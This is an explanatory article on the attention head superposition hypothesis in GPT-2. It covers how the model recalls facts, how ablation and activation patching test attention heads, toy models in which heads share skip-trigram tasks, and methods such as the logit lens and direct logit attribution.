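# Attention head superposition in GPT-2 and causal tests of how the model recalls facts

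## GPT-2, its attention heads and the recall of a fact

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, move information from one word to another through components called attention heads. Attention head superposition is the hypothesis that a transformer can carry out more separate attention operations than it has heads, because several heads can share one operation and one head can take part in several. If so, studying the heads one by one would show only parts of these operations.

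Much of the evidence comes from testing GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019, on the simple task of factual recall. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a good model continues with "Italy". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model has to get it from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Factual recall suits this work because the answer is one word and the prompt is easy to vary.

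Researchers split such a fact into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) write these as a tuple (*s*, *r*, *a*) in *Summing Up the Facts*, where another of their examples is (Germany, has capital city, Berlin). A wrong answer may fit only the subject, as "Rome" does for the Colosseum, or only the relation, as "Spain" does. Only the correct attribute fits both, so a model has to combine two sources of information to find it.

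### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that they built by merging frequent sequences of bytes. A common word has its own token, but a rarer one such as "Colosseum" may be split into several and so take up more than one position.

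Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model looks up the token's row in an embedding matrix $W_E$ and adds a vector for the position:

$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer adds to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps as

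$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each step. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into 50,257 logits, one score for each token that could come next. If the model recalls the fact, " Italy" has the highest logit.

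Every step adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of everything the components added. It therefore makes sense to ask what one head contributed.

The MLP layers process each position separately, so only attention can move information about the Colosseum to the final "of", where the model predicts the next word. Attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the vectors at "Colosseum" are identical whether the prompt continues with "is in the country of" or with some other relation. They can hold facts about the building, but they cannot depend on which fact is needed to complete the prompt. The model has to select that fact at a later position, and attention heads are the obvious place to look for this selection.

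### What one head computes

At each position $i$, a head assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head passes the vector at each source position through a fixed matrix, multiplies by the weight and adds up the results:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Suppose a head at the final "of" puts a weight of 0.6 on the last token of "Colosseum", 0.3 on "country" and 0.1 on the rest. Its output is then 0.6 times the result of applying $W_{OV}$ to the "Colosseum" vector, plus 0.3 times the result for the "country" vector, plus a small remainder. The subject and the relation contribute separate terms to this sum.

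The weights come from a second matrix, which scores each pair of positions:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Softmax is the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head's QK circuit, which determines the positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ belongs to its OV circuit, which determines what the head reads from those positions and what it writes.

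*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to justify studying the QK and OV circuits separately. A researcher runs the model once, records every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the QK circuit has no effect, and each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Once the weight on a source token is fixed, the effect of attending to it depends only on that token. A researcher can therefore study which tokens a head attends to separately from what effect attending to a given token, such as "Colosseum", would have.

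The two circuits are separate within one head, but they still affect each other across layers, because the vectors that a head in layer 10 compares and copies already contain the outputs of earlier heads.

The split also limits what a single head can do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". As a result, the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads, one for each phrase, could avoid this error, but a model has a limited number of heads.

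### Two sizes of an old model

The experiments on facts mostly use the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. Radford and colleagues gave the number of layers and the width of each model, but not the number of heads. *gpt config*, a documentation page for code that loads these models, lists the head counts.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 25 |
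| Heads in total | 144 | 1,200 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,600 |
| Dimensions per head | 64 | 64 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.56 billion |

Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10. Each head works in only 64 dimensions, so it can read and write only a small part of what the residual stream holds.

Both models are tiny and weak by the standards of 2026, but they remain in use, partly because so much work on them already exists. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and described a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Later researchers use that circuit as a reference. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares methods of finding circuits on this task and two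 others in GPT-2 small, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses two known GPT-2 circuits to compare the model with DistilGPT-2, a compressed six-layer copy.

Size is the other reason. With 144 heads, some questions have exhaustive answers. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, took the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task and tested all 16,384 subsets of them. They measured how often swapping in a subset's activations from another prompt also swapped the answer. No single head and no pair among the 144 met their threshold, while a set of three did. In five models with the same architecture and different random seeds, two heads were enough. So the number of heads behind a behaviour is partly an accident of training. (A need for three heads is not yet superposition, since each of the three might have its own distinct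 job.)

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts in a model's memory, tested GPT-2 XL alongside newer models. It intervened on growing shares of the heads in four models. The effect levelled off after about 2% of the heads in Qwen3-4B (roughly 23 heads) and about 5% in GPT-2 XL (roughly 60 heads).

Findings from GPT-2 may not generalise to other models, though. Each GPT-2 head has its own keys, which help determine its attention scores, and its own values, which carry the content it copies. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models on three kinds of circuit. It found that circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, but were diffuse and hard to break by removing particular heads in models with the older design. If that result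 holds up, GPT-2's design causes some of the spreading across heads that researchers find in it.

### Superposition in two dimensions

Researchers applied the idea of superposition to features before they applied it to attention heads. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers commonly picture it as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can still store more features than they have dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

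Their network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and approximates the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally important sparse features in two dimensions, with no bias $b$, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −½.

If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the features exactly. If the first two are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network detects both features at half their strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

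Whether superposition helps depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, each active on 5% of inputs independently of the others. Two or more features coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, whereas a network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would make an error on 5%. When features are dense, they coincide often, and dropping the extra feature works better. Elhage and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained networks with five features and two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were dense, and arranged all five as a pentagon when they were sparse. Without the ReLU, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighed the interference. They warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks.

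Superposition differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition implies polysemanticity, because when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a two-neuron layer can represent two features as directions at right angles to each other and diagonal to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

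For heads, the counterpart of a feature is an attention unit, a single operation that a researcher could describe separately, such as "from the end of a prompt about location, fetch the landmark's country". Attention head superposition would mean that the model stores more attention units than it has heads, with each unit spread over several heads and each head holding parts of several units. The units would interfere, as the features in the triangle do, but sparsity would again limit the interference, because few texts require a landmark's country and most units would be inactive at any moment. Superposition requires more than one head having several unrelated functions (polysemanticity) or several heads having the same function (redundancy), and researchers have used toy models to work out stricter criteria.

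### Watching and intervening

Plotting attention weights and picking the head that attends most to "Colosseum" may not find the country-fetching head, because a large weight shows only where the head reads. The head might copy something irrelevant to the answer, or a later layer might cancel what it wrote, as Zhang and colleagues point out for strong activations in general. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how this problem came to light. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention patterns very different from the ones a model had learned led to the same predictions, so a pattern can look sensible to a person and still play no part in the output.

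An intervention changes the activation and leaves the rest of the model free to react. If $F$ is the quantity of interest, say the logit of " Italy", and $o$ is the output of a head, the effect of replacing $o$ with another value $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what changes. A researcher might set the output of L10H7 to zero on the Colosseum prompt and measure how far the logit of " Italy" falls. Using the output's mean over many prompts instead disrupts the model less, because later layers may never have received a zero there in training. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses both methods.

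A fall in the logit shows that the head's output mattered, but not why, because ablation disturbs several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations on such a prompt also reflect that the text is in English and states a location.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in the country of" and saves the output of a head at the last position, then runs the same prompt about the Colosseum and inserts the saved output. If " France" becomes more likely relative to " Italy", the head carries information that differs between the two landmarks. English grammar and the request for a country are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the change. Because a patch can only reveal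 the effect of what differs between the prompts, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest finding the parts that select the attribute by keeping the landmark and changing the relation, for example by pairing a prompt about the Colosseum's city with one about its country.

Both methods are less reliable when heads overlap in function. As Kadem and Zheng note, if either of two heads can supply the country, removing one changes little and each looks unimportant. Their effect shows only when both are removed. Other heads also sometimes increase their output after an ablation, a form of self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablating one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

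### The head as a unit

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that most research on attention has studied heads one at a time, even though an attention layer can distribute one computation over several heads. Single heads are convenient to study because the architecture defines them, each has its own matrices, and researchers can switch one off. But the transformer's designers set the boundaries between heads before training, and the computations a model learns need not fit within them.

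The attention head may not be the right unit for explaining how GPT-2 retrieves a fact. In the Colosseum example, one head might retrieve the country by itself, in which case its QK and OV circuits would explain the step. Several heads might each make a different, intelligible contribution to the logit of " Italy", and these contributions would add up to the answer. Or the retrieval might exist only in the combined output of heads that each do other things as well, in which case even an accurate description of a single head would not capture it.

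## Toy models in which heads share more tasks than there are heads

Researchers don't know in advance how many attention units a real language model has, so they can't tell whether the units outnumber the heads. In a toy model, they write the task, count the operations it requires and choose the number of heads. Even so, they have miscounted more than once, and tasks that seemed to need superposition turned out to have simpler solutions.

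### Skip-trigrams

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan of the AI company Anthropic proposed attention head superposition in a short, informal note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Their basic unit of attention was the skip-trigram, written [A]…[B] → [C], which means that if token A appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the next token is likely to be C. One example is "Keep … in → mind".

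The toy models were small one-layer transformers trained on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance would predict. The embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, so the models could learn the trigrams only through their attention heads. The trigrams were "OV-incoherent", meaning that several different current tokens attend back to the same earlier token, and the correct prediction depends on the current token. Elhage and colleagues used a pair of this form, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", to show the limits of a single head.

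Take the trigrams [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. If [0] is absent, the head should favour neither [4] nor [5]. Now suppose [0] appears and receives attention weight $a$. Softmax shrinks every other weight by the same factor, $1-a$, so the other tokens still produce no preference between [4] and [5]. Let $w$ be the amount by which reading [0] favours [4] over [5]. The head's total preference is then

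$$(1-a)\cdot 0 + a\,w = a\,w$$

The OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, so $w$ is the same whether the current token is [1] or [2]. But [1] requires a positive $w$ and [2] a negative one, so a single head cannot handle both trigrams.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan found that when the task contained more incompatible trigrams than the model had heads, at least two heads shared each trigram. They saw this as the attention counterpart of superposition among features, and warned that a circuit stored this way could mislead anyone who interpreted only part of it. They did not yet understand the algorithm the heads used.

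### Two heads that cancel

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained a simpler model with two heads. Whether or not [0] is present, Head 0 attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the trigram, which is [4] after [1] and [5] after [2]. Head 1 attends to [0] when it is present and adds nothing. When [0] is absent, Head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of Head 0's output.

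With 10 as an arbitrary size for the logits, the outputs are:

| Context | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0] present, current token [1] | +10 for [4] | nothing | +10 for [4] |
| [0] absent, current token [1] | +10 for [4] | −10 for [4] | 0 |
| [0] present, current token [2] | +10 for [5] | nothing | +10 for [5] |
| [0] absent, current token [2] | +10 for [5] | −10 for [5] | 0 |

When the outputs cancel, every token is equally likely, which is correct for random text.

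Ablating Head 1 could also be misleading, because the head writes nothing when the trigram applies. A researcher who tested only prompts containing [0] could see no change and conclude that Head 1 plays no part. But without Head 1, the model would predict [4] after every [1].

A third trigram, [0]…[3] → [6], needs no third head. Each OV circuit only has to handle one more token. Anthropic reported that two heads can model a large number of these trigrams with zero loss. The trigrams outnumbered the heads, but the model needed only two operations: predict the completion, and cancel that prediction unless [0] is present. The researchers therefore doubted whether "attention head superposition" was the right name, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. (In a transformer with learned embeddings one head would be enough, since the path that bypasses attention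 could supply Head 0's predictions.)

Trained models usually divided the work less cleanly than the two-head algorithm does, with each head handling a subset of the trigrams. The algorithm still shows that the task did not require superposition.

Counting skip-trigrams was part of the problem. A head that attends more to one token attends less to the others, and a list of separate skip-trigrams leaves this out. Consider a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Knowing just one of the first two letters leaves T and F equally likely after Q, so no sum of skip-trigram scores can predict the last letter. Two heads can predict it, because attending to A or B draws a head's attention away from C and D. The first head attends to B and writes nothing if B is present. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A and writes nothing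 if A is present. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes F for C and T for D.

### One current token, two earlier ones

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe (2023) looked for superposition in a task they called "OV-coherent" because the current token never changes. Their sequences end in the token 0 and contain two "signal" tokens from 1 to 4 among irrelevant ones. The model has to name the pair of signal tokens, in either order, from ten possible pairs, including repeats such as 3 and 3. The task is difficult because what a head should write after reading one signal token depends on the other.

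A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head ranked the tokens in a strict order and attended almost entirely to the highest-ranked token present. Head 0's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and Head 1's was the reverse. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, Head 0 attends to 3, which can happen only if there is no 2, so it raises the logits of the pairs {3,3}, {3,4} and {1,3} but not {2,3}. Head 1 attends to 4, which means there is no 1, and raises the logits of {4,4}, {3,4} and {2,4}, so {3,4} is the only pair that gets support from both heads.

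The scheme also handles repeated signal tokens. If both tokens are 3, both heads attend to 3. Head 0 supports {3,3}, {3,4} and {1,3}, while Head 1 supports {3,3} and {2,3}, so {3,3} gets the most support. The trained model's heads followed this pattern less exactly.

Lawrence Chan, who wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, objected that one head can easily solve the task by attending equally to both signal tokens. Reading a token adds 3 to the score of the pair in which it is doubled and 2 to each other pair that contains it, so the correct pair always scores highest. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, each gets half the attention and adds half as much, so {3,4} scores 2, {3,3} and {4,4} score 1.5, and pairs with only one of the two tokens score 1. If both signal tokens are 3, {3,3} scores 3 and the other pairs containing 3 score 2.

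This solution requires a head with at least four dimensions to keep the four signal tokens apart, and the heads in the main experiment had five. The model therefore had more capacity than the task needed. Chan described each head as representing half a feature, the reverse of superposition.

Greenspan and Wynroe had already noticed that one head could be enough. In reply to Chan, one of them conceded that polysemanticity, distributed representation and interference do not amount to "true" superposition, and was much less impressed by the work in retrospect. That author still defended a smaller claim, that two heads with one dimension each could also solve the task perfectly, even though the easy solution is unavailable there. When the heads did have enough dimensions, training still favoured the reversed preferences.

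The model is more useful as a warning about interpreting heads. The QK and OV circuits are separate matrices, but training can fit them to each other, so Head 0's output when it attends to 3 makes sense only if we know that it would have attended to 2 if 2 had been available.

### Undoing the sharing

Chris Mathwin and two colleagues returned to skip-trigrams in *Gated Attention Blocks*, where they tried to give every shared trigram a head of its own. To illustrate the problem they described two heads that handle three trigrams, one in each head and the third through the sum of both. Suppose the trigrams are [0]…[1] → [4], [0]…[2] → [5] and [0]…[3] → [6]. Only Head A attends to [0] from [1], only Head B attends to it from [2], and both attend to it from [3]. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, would make this work:

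| Written on reading [0] | Logit of [4] | Logit of [5] | Logit of [6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Head B | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Sum of both | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The model predicts [4] after [1], [5] after [2] and [6] after [3]. Neither head ranks [6] first, so a researcher who studied them one at a time would miss the third trigram. Removing Head B would change the prediction after [3] from [6] to [4]. The sharing also makes the model give [6] some unwanted support after [1] and [2].

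This comes much closer to the hypothesis than the cancelling heads do. But the cancelling heads show that two heads could handle all three trigrams exactly, so a shortage of heads does not force a model to share tasks in this way. Training may settle on a solution that works well enough. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that sparse features rarely interfere with one another, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate them.

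Mathwin and his colleagues trained models with two, three and four heads, each on one more trigram than it had heads. They counted a head as encoding a trigram only if the model still ranked the correct completion first no matter which of the other heads they zeroed. By this test, single heads encoded four of the five trigrams in the four-head model, while the fifth, [0]…[4] → [9], depended on all four heads. Unlike the heads in the illustration, the trained heads did not always pay full attention to [0], and the researchers did not work out what mechanism the heads used instead.

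Their remedy was to train a replacement attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head has a gate for every pair of positions:

$$g_{ij} = \text{clamp}(q_i k_j,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are numbers that the head computes from the residual stream at the current position $i$ and the earlier position $j$, and clamp cuts off values below 0 or above 1. The layer multiplies the attention weight $A_{ij}$ by the gate, so a head with a closed gate moves nothing between those positions. Training minimises

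$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha L_{0.6}$$

The first term measures the difference between the new layer's output and the original layer's. The second penalises heads that open their gates for the same pair of positions. Its exponent of 0.6 gives one fully open gate a smaller penalty than two half-open ones, which pushes each transfer of information into a single head. The researchers also fixed the size of the value and output weights, because training could otherwise have lowered the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights huge.

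In all three cases, every trigram ended up in a single head. For example, in the eight-head replacement for the four-head model, one head was enough to predict [9] after [0]…[4], no matter which other heads the researchers removed.

It is less clear that the gates caused the separation. An ordinary layer with eight heads would also have enough heads to use a different one for each of the five trigrams, and Mathwin and his colleagues did not thoroughly compare the new layer with an ordinary one of that size. They also did not establish that the new layer computes its output in the same way as the original. The result shows that separate heads can do the task, but not that the original layer contained five separate units.

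The penalty applies only to heads in the same layer that move information between the same two positions. It does not directly discourage the sharing Greenspan and Wynroe studied, where the heads read different tokens. A reader pointed out in a comment that it also misses sharing between layers. The same reader described a subtler failure, in which three tasks each copy more information than one head can carry, and three heads share them in pairs: heads 1 and 2 for the first task, 2 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 1 for the third. Six heads could give each task its own pair, but each task would still open two gates, so the penalty would be the same and training would not be pushed to separate them.

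### Five features in two heads

In Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly trained a model with only two attention heads to imitate five others, each standing for one true "attentional feature". They generated the data from those five heads, so they didn't have to guess what units the task needed, as they would have if they had written the task by hand.

Each of the five has a fixed, random OV matrix $W_k$. For every training example the researchers fill a residual stream with random numbers and draw a random attention pattern $A^k$ for each feature. Both the patterns and the OV matrices are sparse, with most entries zero. The correct output at position $i$ is

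$$y_i = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W_k\, x_j\right)$$

The model receives the five patterns and the five OV matrices, and learns a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns. It uses this same matrix to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices into two heads:

$$\hat{A}^h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} M_{hk}A^k, \qquad \hat{W}_h = \sum_{k=1}^{5} M_{hk}W_k$$

It then applies the two heads to the residual stream, adds their outputs and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts the ten numbers in $M$ to minimise the mean squared error against the correct output.

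Multiplying out the two heads shows what the model can and cannot get right. Write $m_k$ for column $k$ of $M$, a point in the plane whose two coordinates say how much each head takes part in feature $k$. Before the ReLU, the model's output is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, W_l\, x_j$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the correct ones, and they have the right size if each $m_k$ has length one. The terms with $k \neq l$ are interference, in which the pattern of one feature moves content through the OV matrix of another. They would vanish if the five columns were all at right angles to one another, but a plane can contain only two such directions. The same compromise arises in the feature model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues.

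The researchers plotted the five columns as points and found the geometry "strongly reminiscent" of that earlier model, in which five sparse features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones −0.81. The largest overlaps are negative, which helps because a ReLU removes negative values.

The result depended on sparse OV matrices. With dense ones, Anthropic tended to see no sign of superposition. The formula suggests this is because pattern $k$, whenever it is active, moves some content through every other OV matrix $W_l$, even if pattern $l$ is inactive. Sparse attention patterns therefore cannot prevent this interference between weights. If the OV matrices are sparse too, much of the unwanted content lands on output entries that should be zero, where the ReLU can remove it if it is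 negative, whereas with dense matrices it lands on top of the correct values.

This is the clearest toy example of the hypothesis, because the units exist by construction and outnumber the heads. But the model is given its attention patterns, while a real head has to compute its pattern from QK scores with a softmax. The mixing matrix can contain negative numbers, so a mixed pattern can have negative weights, which a softmax can't produce. The experiment shows that two heads could usefully share five features if they had the right patterns, but not whether QK circuits could form those patterns.

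Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues' later work, *Progress on Attention*, has the same limitation. Their multitoken transcoders, a tool for finding attention features in real models, mix patterns in the same linear way, and they still considered how attention patterns form to be their biggest open question.

### Heads that form their own patterns

Some sharing does appear when softmax heads learn where to attend. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small models that solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. With enough heads, the model gives each problem its own pair, one positive and one negative. Two problems would therefore take four heads, but a model with only three learned to share heads between the problems. Head 1 was negative and worked mainly on the second problem, Head 2 was positive and worked mainly on the first, and Head 3 acted as a negative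 head for the first problem and a positive head for the second.

The model has more heads than problems, so there is no superposition if each problem counts as one task. If the positive and negative roles are counted separately, three heads share four tasks. The second count fits the mechanism better, but a researcher needs to understand the mechanism first.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports weaker signs of superposition in another small transformer. The second-layer heads attended to the same places on average but often differed on individual sequences. Their average attention to the correct token levelled off at about 0.8, and their combined effect was not the sum of their individual effects. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. Redundant heads, which can stand in for one another, could also produce the non-additive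 effects.

### Criteria for superposition

Several more ordinary arrangements resemble head superposition but meet only part of its definition.

A polysemantic head may do each of its jobs without help from other heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain why this is possible for a head and not for an MLP neuron. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head writes in many dimensions, 64 in GPT-2, and can put each job in a different direction. *HeadVis* suggests splitting a polysemantic head into several heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original output. Mathwin and his colleagues instead used ablation to test whether a behaviour survives without the other heads. If it does, the head may be polysemantic, but that behaviour is not in superposition.

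Having more units than heads is a weak criterion for superposition by itself. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, but their outputs have 768 dimensions in total, so the layer could hold 100 units without any two sharing a direction. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* uses the stricter criterion of more features than dimensions, in which case no linear transformation can recover all the features separately.

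When heads are redundant, several of them share one unit even though there are enough heads, and each supports the right answer on its own. But in the example with three trigrams and two heads, each head alone gives the wrong answer after [3], and only the sum of their outputs gives the right one.

Composition is the hardest alternative to rule out. In composition, each head has a distinct job that makes sense by itself, and the behaviour comes from combining those jobs, as with the two cancelling heads. Luger and colleagues exclude a known group of line-breaking heads from their examples of superposition because each head can be interpreted alone, even though together they do something complicated.

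Composition can look like superposition until somebody finds the right description. A small neural network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a case where neurons seem to mix unrelated inputs because some respond to $x+y$ and others to $x-y$. But the problem has only two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition. The skip-trigram heads from May 2023 were similarly puzzling until July.

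A convincing example in a real model would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads attend between the same tokens. For the Colosseum prompt, it might be a group of heads whose sum favours " Italy" although no single head does. Luger and colleagues also suggest looking for a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each appear to do something else when strongly active. They suspect that such cases exist, but in May 2026 they had no confirmed example from a large language model. They also considered it unclear whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that real heads do.

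## Ways to visualise what a head reads and writes

To find a shared unit in a real model, a researcher first has to see what each head does. A head outputs hundreds of numbers at each position, which nobody can read directly. Every visualisation replaces them with a few numbers that people can interpret, such as the weight on a word, and so loses some information.

Chughtai and colleagues published word-by-word figures for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which make the differences between these methods easy to see. The figures come from Pythia-2.8b, not GPT-2. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel instead of one after the other, but both still add their outputs to the residual stream, so the same formulas apply. Chughtai and colleagues also found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, although the names of individual Pythia heads don't apply there.

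### The attention map

An attention map is a grid of the weights $A_{ij}$, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. The row for the final "of" matters most here, because the model predicts the sport at that position. Adding up the weights on all the subject's tokens gives the head's total attention to Michael Jordan:

$$A_{\text{subject}} = \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} A_{\text{end},\,j}$$

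By this measure, Pythia's L22H17 attends very strongly to the subject whenever the subject is a basketball player, regardless of the requested fact. L17H2 attends more to the subject when the requested fact is a country or a city. The map therefore shows whether a head's attention depends on the request.

GPT-2's attention maps contain many recognisable patterns. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) displays the heads as a grid of small maps. In its example, L0H1 attends to the current token and L2H2 to the previous one. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) also shows heads that pick out list items, verbs and acronyms.

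Most of the attention in GPT-2 small is less informative because it goes to the first token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that this token received 57% of attention on average across 100,000 sentences, and over 97% in some heads. Heads seem to attend there by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant. More recent work, such as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), calls such a token an attention sink. Chughtai and colleagues started their prompts with "Fact:" because it slightly improved the model's answers, but the prefix also makes the maps easier to read. Without it, "Michael" could be the first token, and attention to the subject would be hard to tell from attention to the sink.

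The map of L22H17 would look the same whether the head wrote " basketball", " Chicago" or almost nothing after attending to "Jordan".

### The logit lens

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the residual stream after layer $l$ and applies the steps that normally follow the last layer:

$$\text{lens}^l(t) = \text{LN}(x^l_{\text{end}}) \cdot u_t$$

LN is the final layer normalisation, and $u_t$ is the column for token $t$ in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into logits. Researchers usually plot the highest-scoring token at each layer and position. On the Jordan prompt, this plot would show the first layer where " basketball" scores highest. Early layers often give superficial or unrelated words, according to *PatchLens* (2026), and later ones converge on the final answer.

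The method assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and hard to interpret even where it seemed to work, because the representation of a feature can drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $M^l$ and a vector $c^l$ that researchers train for each layer:

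$$\text{tuned}^l(t) = \text{LN}(M^l x^l_{\text{end}} + c^l) \cdot u_t$$

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the problem in the middle layers as well documented. A correction trained to address it might learn to work out the answer itself, so *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) allows the correction only to rescale and shift each dimension. The paper studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations, and reports that they can steer a model even where the logit lens cannot decode the answer. The lens's failure to decode an answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

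A positive result must be interpreted carefully too. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10. The lens also decodes the whole residual stream at once, so it cannot show which head supplied " basketball".

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the same readout to one component. Because the final vector is a sum, its logits would split into one share per component if layer normalisation did not come in between. Normalisation divides the vector by a scale $\sigma$ that depends on the whole sum. Researchers therefore take $\sigma$ from the complete run and use it for every component. The remaining steps are linear and can be folded into $u_t$, which leaves

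$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = \frac{h_{\text{end}} \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is the output of head $h$ at the final position. Apart from constant terms, the shares of all the heads, the MLP layers and the original embedding add up to the logit of $t$.

On the Jordan prompt, L22H15 contributes most to the logit of " basketball", adding 1.427. That multiplies the token's probability by about four relative to a token whose logit the head does not change. But the head also adds 1.354 to the logit of " games", so by itself it makes " basketball" only about 8% more likely relative to " games". The head clearly promotes sports words, but it barely separates the right one from the others.

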